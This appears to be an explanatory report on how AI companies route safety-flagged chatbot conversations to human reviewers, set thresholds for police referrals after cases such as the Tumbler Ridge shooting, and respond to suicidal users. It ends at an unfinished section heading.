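# Human review behind automated safety flags in consumer AI: staffing, training and accountability

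## What happens after an AI system flags a conversation

Companies that offer chatbots to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use software to scan users' conversations for signs of suicide, violence or abuse. Classifiers do much of this scanning by scoring a message or a whole conversation for signs of a given harm. A high enough score produces a flag, which means the conversation may need attention. Human reviewers then read the conversation and decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the account, alert a relative or call the police. The reviewers, their rules and their tools make up the escalation layer, which can have several review tiers. At each tier, a reviewer either closes the case or passes it to someone more expert.

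Reviewing for distress is newer than reviewing for crime. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but did not yet search for signs of self-harm. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that a small team was reading the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might report some of them to the police. Al-Sibai reported in the technology site Futurism that the news angered many people. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) revealed that people also read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, which is separate from safety review.

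### From the classifier to a decision

Suppose a man writes to ChatGPT several times about the manager who fired him. At first he wants help with a letter of complaint, but by the second week he is asking when the office car park empties and how long police take to reach the area. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how the company would handle such a conversation.

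OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), blocklists and hash-matching to check what users write and how they behave. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, so it can't detect the man's messages, which nobody has catalogued before. Most of the messages are also harmless when read individually. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only from a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published two weeks later, describes updates that help ChatGPT itself pick up such gradual cues.

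After a tool flags a conversation, a reviewer trained in OpenAI's policies opens it in a secure system, with limited access to the user's information. The reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The user might be venting, planning a crime novel or watching a building they intend to attack. If the reviewer thinks the risk is low, the case ends there or moves down the queue. If the messages break OpenAI's rules or suggest that the user may commit violence, the company can act immediately. Unclear cases go to more detailed human review.

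The small share of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm reach an in-depth investigation. OpenAI's staff assess the overall level of risk against structured criteria. In other fields, this usually means a fixed set of questions that every assessor must answer. OpenAI has not described the questions or how it weighs the answers. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. The fired man's case could well be one, since he has named no weapon or date.

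The possible outcomes run from nothing at all to a call to the police:

- The reviewer dismisses the flag.
- The user sees help resources, such as a local crisis line. ChatGPT offers these during the conversation, without waiting for a reviewer.
- The company warns the user or restricts what the account can do. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* includes limits on access and on sharing content.
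- The company bans the user. OpenAI disables the account, may close the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
- The company sends a notification, a message telling a parent, or a contact the user has chosen, that the user may be at risk.
- The company makes a referral, a report of the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative.

One case can have more than one of these outcomes. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, stays between OpenAI and the user.

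Anthropic's system has a similar outline. According to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each detecting one kind of harm. A classifier can trigger extra instructions to Claude during a conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from answering. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may warn users or close their accounts. It says it combines automated systems with human review, but it does not set out the tiers as OpenAI does. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) summarised a rare outside account, the arrest report in a Florida case, in which an automated flag was followed by human review and then police involvement. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when the article appeared.

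### Right and wrong decisions

A classifier can be right or wrong whether or not it flags a conversation. The table shows these four outcomes for a million conversations, with figures invented for illustration. A hundred of the conversations are serious. The classifier flags 90 of those and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Truly serious | Not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (correct alarms) | 9,999 (false alarms) |
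| Not flagged | 10 (missed cases) | 989,901 (correctly left alone) |

In this table, the base rate, or the share of all conversations that are truly serious, is 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. Sensitivity is the share of truly serious cases that the classifier catches, here 90 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly serious, here 90 out of 10,089, or only about 0.9%. Precision is this low mostly because of the base rate. Harmless conversations outnumber serious ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on the harmless ones produces 9,999 false flags, compared with 90 correct ones. Engineers can raise precision by requiring a higher score before the classifier flags a conversation, but it will then miss more of the serious ones.

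The same measures apply to reviewers. If they recognise 90% of the serious cases that reach them and wrongly escalate 2% of the harmless ones, they pass on 81 serious cases and about 200 harmless ones. This raises precision from under 1% to about 29%, but lowers the sensitivity of the whole process from 90% to 81%. An extra tier of review can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover the ten serious conversations that the classifier missed, because reviewers never see them.

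### Why people check the flags

If a company with this imaginary classifier automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one. Sending the police to every flagged user would be far worse. Software also has trouble identifying these false alarms, because people ask chatbots about massacres when they are studying history, writing fiction or frightened by the news. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

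People also check the classifiers themselves. Anthropic says in an older page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, that it queues human reviews to decide edge cases and to audit its automated systems. OpenAI says in its 2024 transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act that human raters periodically check what its systems produce. These checks could also find the missed cases if raters sample conversations that no classifier flagged, but OpenAI does not say in the report whether they do. It also says that it has engaged investigators to search particular services for particular harms, which is another way to find what the classifiers overlook.

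Some sanctions don't require a new human decision, though. In the same report, OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings, and may cut off access after repeated misuse. Human agents typically decide the individual violations that can lead to termination, so a reviewer who finds against a user in a minor case may be adding to a record that later gets the account terminated.

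### How the work differs from content moderation and crisis lines

Reviewing flagged chatbot conversations differs from the moderation work that social media companies have employed people to do for years. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) says people often understand risk on social media as exposure to harmful content or as contact between users. A conversation with a chatbot is private, personal and sustained, and it involves one user. A moderator who removes a social media post protects the people who would have seen it. A private chat has no such audience, so the reviewer has to judge what the user may go on to do, which is much harder than deciding whether a post breaks a rule.

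Other users can report a public post, but normally only the user sees a private chat. OpenAI accepts user reports, but few people report themselves, so detection relies heavily on classifiers. Reviewers may also be reading words that the writer didn't mean for any human to see. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a worker named Sarah who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

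Crisis-line counsellors, like reviewers, deal with private distress, but they can talk to the person. If a caller mentions pills, the counsellor can ask how many there are and whether anyone else is at home, and can revise a first impression within a minute. The caller has also chosen to make contact, whereas a reviewer has a written record, possibly hours old, from someone who may not know that anyone is reading. None of the actions that OpenAI and Anthropic list includes a conversation between reviewer and user. In the case of the fired man, the reviewer cannot ask why he wants to know police response times, though his answer might settle the matter.

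Reviewers also don't usually find out what happened next. A user whose flag was dismissed may be fine, or may come to harm without anyone connecting it to the chat. The company loses sight of users it bans. Even a case that becomes public can stay ambiguous. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic reported a San Francisco user over an alleged threat to its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him when it published its story on 4 September. It is hard to say which column of the table he belongs in. Reviewers who never learn the outcome cannot use experience to correct their judgement, and the company cannot count its missed cases by waiting for them to surface.

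### What the companies disclose about their reviewers

OpenAI has published more about how cases are routed than about the people who handle them. It says that reviewers are trained on its policies and protocols, that their access to user data is limited, and that experts help with hard cases. Its 2024 EU report adds that internal experts regularly review the agents' performance and provide more training when they see a pattern of mistakes. None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers, the qualifications they need, or how often they are wrong. In August 2025 OpenAI called the team that reads threats to others "small", and the Pulitzer Center article describes "a tiny group" unable to keep up with millions of messages. Outsiders cannot work out from these descriptions how many conversations each person reads in a day.

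The 2024 report's section on accuracy and possible rates of error gives no error rate for the human agents. Its figures are for a classifier. A new version improved by 42% on an internal test that combines precision and sensitivity across all possible thresholds, and the improvement was consistent across 98% of the languages tested. The section gives this relative gain without a starting point, so readers cannot tell from it how many flags are false.

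Anthropic says its Safeguards team draws on policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, but does not list mental health. The company also consults outside specialists, including ThroughLine, an organisation that works in online crisis support. It says they help shape its policies and Claude's answers, but does not say that they read flagged conversations. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies leave out who decides to call the police, how fast and at what threshold, and this is true of the documents discussed here.

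In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The overturned bans equal about 3% of appeals and roughly 0.1% of bans, but neither figure is a reliable error rate. Appeals amounted to less than 4% of bans, and a wrongly banned user may just open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. The total also covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic does not separate bans that a person decided from bans that software imposed. Most importantly, appeals can reveal only false alarms, because nobody appeals when a flag is wrongly dismissed.

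OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data and reports of child abuse material but has nothing on reviewers. The company has also disclosed more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it did not say how many users or conversations these came from. Outsiders cannot calculate precision without knowing how many of the referrals concerned real danger, and to calculate sensitivity they would also need an estimate of the cases OpenAI missed.

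Tests by outsiders cannot fill this gap, because they measure the models and their filters rather than what human reviewers do with a flag. Between May and June 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's chatbot. It obtained harmful content in about one attempt in three, but it contains no information about how reviewers at any of the four companies handle flags.

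European law may reveal some of the missing figures. The EU's reporting templates require platforms to state how many moderators they employ, in-house and through contractors, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. OpenAI and Anthropic both file these templates as spreadsheets, which are the place to look for a headcount. But Anthropic's filing covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The only error rate on the European Commission's list of required disclosures is for automated moderation, so a company could report it in full without publishing how often its reviewers are wrong. OpenAI has separately promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work, but according to Rijo it has not said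 which measures the report will contain.

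## Deciding when to report a threat to the police

A referral threshold is the rule a company uses to decide when a flagged conversation goes to the police. It sets how serious, likely and imminent the harm must be, and how much evidence the company needs before it gives up the user's privacy. The company may stay silent about someone who goes on to kill if the threshold is too high, but a threshold that is too low sends police to the homes of people who were joking, writing fiction or letting off steam.

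Companies mostly set their own rules for when to report a threat to the police. Canada's privacy law does not require private companies to report troubling behaviour, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (February 2026). In the United States, the Stored Communications Act permits but does not require the providers it covers to hand over messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury. The act's focus on emergencies probably helps explain why companies write their thresholds around imminent danger.

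### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

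Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal discussion comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Van Rootselaar had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. They said about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had considered contacting the police, but O'Leary's letter does not mention the debate.

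According to The Next Web (2026), the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", whereas the leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". If this is right, the employees' description almost matched the company's own criterion for a referral, and the two groups interpreted the same rule differently. Better wording alone might not have resolved their disagreement.

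Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed this account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary does not say when Van Rootselaar opened the account or what it contained.

On 10 February 2026 a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and injured at least 25. Police identified the suspect as Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who had apparently died by suicide at the school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack. Two weeks later Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa. On 26 February O’Leary wrote that under its newer rules OpenAI would refer the June account "if it were discovered today".

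Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting, although David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it could have. Police already knew Van Rootselaar. According to The Wall Street Journal, they had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. One more report might therefore have changed little. But without a referral, neither the police nor OpenAI knew about both the guns and the scenarios. An officer deciding whether to return the guns might have decided differently after reading several days of imagined shootings. The Journal does not date the visits, so it isn't clear whether any officer would have had that chance.

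### What changed in OpenAI's test

OpenAI has described its old test for reporting users to the police in several ways. In August 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. After the shooting, a spokeswoman said a referral had required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's phrase, "credible and imminent planning", is narrower still, because a person can be dangerous without having planned anything.

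The newer test still requires an imminent and credible risk, but the evidence that can establish it has changed. O'Leary says OpenAI made its criteria more flexible because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in ChatGPT. The old criteria evidently gave these details more weight, but OpenAI has not published those criteria, so it is unclear whether a reviewer needed all three details.

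Two invented conversations show the difference. In the first, a woman tells ChatGPT that her brother-in-law has cheated her out of an inheritance, and that on Saturday she will take her husband's pistol to his house and shoot him. She has named a target, a weapon and a day, so a reviewer who believes her would refer the case under either test. If her earlier messages show that she is writing a crime novel, the risk isn't credible and neither test requires a referral.

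The second conversation is with the fired man from the previous section, who asks when the office car park empties and how long police take to reach the area. He has a likely target but has mentioned no weapon, date or wish to hurt anyone. Under the old test, a reviewer looking for a plan would find only some odd questions, and the police would probably not hear about him. Under the newer test, the reviewer can treat the questions themselves as signs of planning, and can refer him to the police if they suggest he may act soon. Another reviewer applying the same test might decide that he wants to collect his belongings without meeting his old colleagues, and fears that someone will call the police on him. The newer test should catch more people who keep their plans to themselves, but reviewers are also more likely to disagree.

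The word "imminent" remains a problem. The Tumbler Ridge shooting took place more than seven months after the ban, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI may have applied its old test correctly and still failed to report someone who later killed people. OpenAI says it would refer the account today, which means either that reviewers would now infer an imminent danger from the same messages or that the company now uses the word more loosely.

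The date of the change also matters, because if OpenAI relaxed its criteria in the autumn of 2025, it had time before the shooting to recheck accounts it had banned for violence under the stricter criteria. O'Leary does not say whether it did. The letter puts the change only "several months" earlier, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for a date.

### How threat assessors and clinicians decide

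Psychologists and police officers who assess threats distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats never act on them, and some attackers never threaten their targets. To judge whether someone poses a threat, assessors often use structured professional judgement. They rate a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence, consider how the factors fit together in the case, and reach an overall view of the risk. The list keeps them from overlooking a factor or fixing on one alarming sentence. They don't simply add up the ratings, because one factor can matter more than all the others.

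TRAP-18, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, is a list of this kind. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed it to assess people who may carry out terrorist attacks alone. Ten of its 18 indicators are long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance, an ideology, a thwarted career or a mental disorder, and many people who never hurt anyone have several of them. The other eight are warning behaviours, which suggest an attack may be closer. Under the protocol, even one warning behaviour is a reason to manage the case actively instead of just monitoring it. The table applies these eight to the fired man.

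| Warning behaviour | Meaning | The fired man |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Possibly: the questions about the car park and the police |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause | Possibly: two weeks of messages about his manager |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or admiring earlier attackers | No sign |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, to test one's ability | Unknown |
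| Energy burst | A rise in activity connected with the target | Unclear without the rest of his account history |
| Leakage | Telling a third party that one intends to harm the target | No sign |
| Last resort | Desperation, or a belief that only violence is left | No sign; he began with a letter of complaint |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | Unknown: he may have emailed the manager |

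A workplace threat assessor would get the missing information by talking to the manager, the man's family and perhaps the man himself. A police officer might also check whether he owns a gun. A reviewer at OpenAI can't do any of this. That is a reason to refer him to the police, who can find out what the company can't, but also a reason for caution, because the company would be sending the police after him based on two entries marked "possibly".

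TRAP-18 does not fit this work perfectly. Neither the fired man nor a typical school shooter is obviously a terrorist, and much of the research behind it studied people who had already attacked or had planned to. Such research can show that attackers often displayed these behaviours, but not how many harmless ChatGPT users also do. Because serious cases are so rare, a company needs that number to predict how many of its referrals would be false alarms. OpenAI has not published its own structured criteria, so outsiders cannot compare them with an established protocol.

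Clinicians have faced a version of this problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request. He seemed rational to them, and they let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

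Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's Supreme Court recognised a duty to protect. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later narrowed therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Some other states require therapists to act, while others only permit them to breach confidentiality.

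A chatbot company could not adopt this duty as it stands, because its reviewers can't question a user as a therapist questions a patient. A duty to protect an identifiable victim is also of little use when a user writes about shooting unnamed people in an unnamed school. The case also suggests that a company's job may not end when it calls the police, because the psychologist called them and Tarasoff still died. In his dissent, Justice William Clark argued that patients who feared exposure would stop confiding in therapists, so fewer dangerous people would get treatment. Chatbot users may likewise stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, and would then miss any advice that might calm them.

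### How many referrals OpenAI makes

OpenAI now reports users far more often than it once did. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI usually referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the news digest Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Employees had pushed at a meeting for more reports, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI has since announced that it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of more than 800 a year, or about 27 times the top of the earlier range.

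The newer criteria are an obvious explanation, but ChatGPT may also have more users, its classifiers may be flagging more conversations, and staff may have become more cautious after Tumbler Ridge. The two figures may not count the same thing, since the first comes from a newspaper and the second from the company. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter. The company also didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, or how many led to arrests or charges.

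Even a full series of totals could not show whether the extra referrals were justified. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 30 referrals in an earlier year concerned people who would have attacked someone. If the 800 in a later year include 40 such people, OpenAI is reporting four times as many future attackers, while its precision has fallen from 33% to 5%. If they include only 10, it is reporting no more future attackers than before and 770 more harmless people. The published total would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to check what the police found after the referrals to tell them apart.

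Arrest figures would help only a little, since in some places the threat itself is a crime and an arrest there doesn't show that the person would have attacked anyone. It is also hard to tell whether a police visit prevented an attack, because a man who never attacks anyone after the visit might not have done so anyway.

### Referrals that people dispute

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as evidence. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to Rijo, who relied on a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, police accused the man of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and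 an order to stay away from his son.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the farmer meant what he wrote, but if he didn't, he lost almost two months of freedom and contact with his son because of it. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that he had set up a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI should not leave them out, because evidence that the chatbot encouraged him could affect the company's own liability.

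A deputy in a Florida stalking case also saw only the suspect's half of the ChatGPT logs, according to The Daily Wire, and concluded that they showed rehearsal and planning. The deputy had other evidence to support that conclusion. The suspect had sent his former girlfriend explicit messages from disposable phone numbers, and had sent her the name of her gym while she was inside. Such evidence makes a referral much easier to trust, but reviewers normally don't have it.

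Anthropic's San Francisco referral is the opposite case. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, Anthropic told the police that the man intended to kill its employees. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* draws on The San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report. The man said he had been joking. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's safeguards had worked as intended.

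More than three and a half days is a long delay if a man with a rifle is about to attack, and if he wasn't, it is hard to see why the case was an emergency. It isn't clear how much of that time passed before anyone read his messages, so the cause could have been a staffing problem, such as a weekend backlog, or a slow decision. The American Prospect adds that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy, so officers had to judge whether he was joking without reading what he wrote.

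The messages from the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported in September were less ambiguous. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) cites the arrest report, which alleges that at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September she wrote that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office "right" then. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had a new gun. She gave a target, a means and a time, so even OpenAI's old test would have supported a referral. She later told investigators that she used the chatbot as a diary.

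Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The felony charge, under a Florida law on written threats, carries up to 15 years in prison. Her arraignment was set for 2 November, according to *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026). The law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so her defence could question whether a message to a chatbot counts. She may have committed a crime by writing that she would shoot someone, even if she never meant to do it. Reviewers should know that a referral can lead to criminal charges as well as a welfare check, which is a visit by police or other responders to someone who may be in danger.

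Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* describes another case, besides the one in San Francisco, in which Anthropic reported a threat against itself. A man in South Korea threatened the company's headquarters while talking to Claude. Anthropic gave his messages and data to the FBI, and the police who visited him found no dangerous materials. In October, Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) had already cited a count of at least three Claude conversations that had reached police since August.

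Anthropic has good reason to take such threats seriously. Brinsa mentions a report that guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. The company told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". But a company judging a threat against itself may find it harder to be sceptical than if the target were a stranger. The Florida case had a similar problem in the police response, since the sheriff's office that the woman had threatened also arrested and investigated her.

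### What happens when police receive too many reports

Child protection shows what reporting threats could look like on a much larger scale. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of. They report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI alone made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the third quarter.

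In 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of this system, based on interviews with people at platforms, at the center and in the police. They found that officers received more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which ones mattered most. A report that would lead to a man who was abusing a child could look no more serious than one that would lead nowhere. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the offence. Companies face penalties for failing to report but not for reporting too much, which gives them an incentive to report doubtful cases.

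The researchers also described a legal obstacle related to human review. Companies often use software to detect known images and report them without anyone looking. If a company does not state that a person has viewed the file, the police may need a warrant to open it, because the US Constitution limits searches. A reviewer who looks at the file and records having done so can therefore save an investigator days of work.

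An image that matches the fingerprint of known abuse material is usually illegal whatever its sender intended, whereas the danger in a threat of violence depends largely on intent. A large number of reported threats would therefore be even harder to sort than the same number of reported images. Two hundred referrals a quarter, spread over several countries, won't overwhelm the police, but a law that required every chatbot company to report threats and penalized those that didn't might produce enough reports to do so.

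### Writing the threshold and choosing who applies it

A company might start with a rule that it refers a user to the police when trained assessors have reasonable grounds to believe that the user may kill or seriously injure someone else, and that the police could act on the information. The user need not have named a victim, a weapon or a date. "Reasonable grounds" means more than a bad feeling but less than proof, which a reviewer will almost never have.

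The rule must also define how soon the danger has to be, which a company could do by creating two kinds of referral. An emergency referral would cover signs that a user may act within hours or days, and would go to the local police immediately, including at weekends. A lower-priority referral would cover a serious danger with no date, and would go to a police contact who could compare it with what the force already knew. Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 looks like a case for the second kind, which could go to the direct contacts that O'Leary promised to set up with Canadian police. In the United States, a company would need legal advice before making a lower-priority referral, because the exception for disclosing messages is meant for emergencies.

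Anthropic's published wording shows why such definitions matter. Constantin reports that the company's privacy policy allows it to give data to the police where this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. That covers a plan to burn down an empty warehouse next year. By contrast, the company's page about government requests describes an exception to the usual legal process for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. A reviewer with only these two sentences as guidance could refer almost any serious threat to the police or almost none, depending on which one they followed.

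No reviewer should have to make this decision alone. The first reviewer can gather the messages and explain the concern, and someone trained in threat assessment can then rate the indicators and recommend an outcome. A senior person on call should decide within a fixed time, after hearing from a mental health expert if the case is unclear. If the senior person rejects a recommendation to refer a case to the police, he or she should write down why. In June 2025 about a dozen employees seem to have argued for a referral and lost, and outsiders know the result but not the reasons. Lawyers should be part of the discussion, but it would be unwise to give them the final say because their job is to limit the company's legal exposure. When the threat is against the company, the decision should go to someone outside the team that guards its executives.

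The company must decide separately whether to ban the user. A ban is quick and protects the company's service, but it may alert the user that someone is watching, and the company loses its best view of what the user does next. After the June ban, the police had no report to investigate, and OpenAI did not notice the second account. A ban alone seems inadequate when a case is serious enough for a long internal argument about calling the police.

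The referral should include the flagged messages, the chatbot's replies around them, the times, and a plain statement of what the reviewers don't know. Sending the user's whole history would expose far more private material, much of it useless. The company should also keep records of cases that fell just short of the threshold. If it later relaxes the rule, as OpenAI did, it can review them again.

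Companies should expect outsiders to read their internal guidance on threats eventually. Florida prosecutors have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats to others, going back to March 2024, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

### Who should set the threshold

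After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians wanted companies to report more threats. The ministers who met OpenAI said they were disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would step in if the company did not change. Eby called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge. He said companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds, especially when they faced no consequences for falling short, and called for a national minimum for all of them, Global News reported.

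OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Leaving this decision to the company is a problem because neither the user nor the possible victim takes part in it or knows about it.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but he opposes lowering the threshold for reporting. He argues that making companies responsible for reporting private conversations would encourage them to watch their users more closely, and that harmless people could face police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that such a duty would stop at chatbots, because the same reasoning would apply to the emails, text messages and stored documents that technology companies handle.

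Geist's worry about surveillance is reasonable, although OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations without a legal duty to report threats. The effect of such a duty would depend largely on how legislators wrote it. If companies had to report only the threats they happened to find, some might decide to look less. If they also had to search for threats, the law would require the surveillance he fears. In either case, penalizing missed threats but not false alarms would recreate the incentives of the CyberTipline.

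Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for contacting the police, along with yearly totals of their disclosures. A careful attacker could learn from the standards what to avoid writing, but people who use a chatbot as a diary would at least know when a company might contact the police. If the published standards proved too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones, which is close to what Eby wants. But Eby wants a legal minimum so that companies report more often, while Geist thinks a lower threshold would lead to far too many reports.

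## Deciding how to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm

A suicidal user is usually the only person in danger, so a company that goes to the police breaches the privacy of the person it wants to help. When a user threatens someone else, going to the police can protect a person who knows nothing about the conversation. A clumsy response can also hurt a suicidal user. A ban punishes them for confiding, and a police visit may terrify someone who mainly needed to talk to a friend.

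OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts that at about 1.35 million people, assuming 900 million users. Very few of them will die that week, and no emergency service could visit them all.

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm conversations to the police, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an exception for users under 18. If one was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent. OpenAI's April 2026 account of how it handles dangerous conversations mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

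### Four responses, from least to most intrusive

The table lists the main responses to a suicidal user. The more intrusive the response, the more a reviewer needs to know before choosing it.

| Response | Who learns about the crisis | What the reviewer must establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Help resources in the chat | Nobody new | Nothing, since the chatbot shows them automatically; a reviewer can check later that they appeared and suited the user's country |
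| Live handover to a crisis line | A counsellor | That the user agrees, and that a service in the user's country and language has someone free |
| Notification | A parent or a contact the user has chosen | That the concern is serious, current and about the user, and that nothing in the chat suggests the recipient is a danger |
| Welfare check | Police or other responders, and often family and neighbours | That an attempt is under way or very close, that gentler responses have failed or would take too long, and where the user is |

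Showing crisis resources doesn't reduce the user's privacy, but it leaves the next step to someone who may be exhausted or ashamed. ChatGPT recommended the 988 Lifeline, the US crisis line reached by calling or texting 988, to Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. It is unclear whether she contacted it. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how ill she was, but her exchanges with the chatbot ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed even to refer users to resources.

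Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. A live handover would provide that connection by having a counsellor join the conversation or phone the user, who would not have to look up a number and start again with a stranger. ChatGPT gives users a crisis line's details, but OpenAI does not describe such a handover.

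Crisis lines might struggle to cope if AI companies handed users over to them. The 988 Lifeline has received 23.3 million contacts since July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). That is very roughly 120,000 a week. If 50,000 American ChatGPT users accepted a handover each week, demand would rise by about 40%. KFF already expects centres to find it harder to maintain capacity as demand grows and state budgets tighten. A company that wanted to hand users over should therefore agree with the crisis line beforehand on how many to send, and probably pay for some of the counsellors.

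### The Raine complaint

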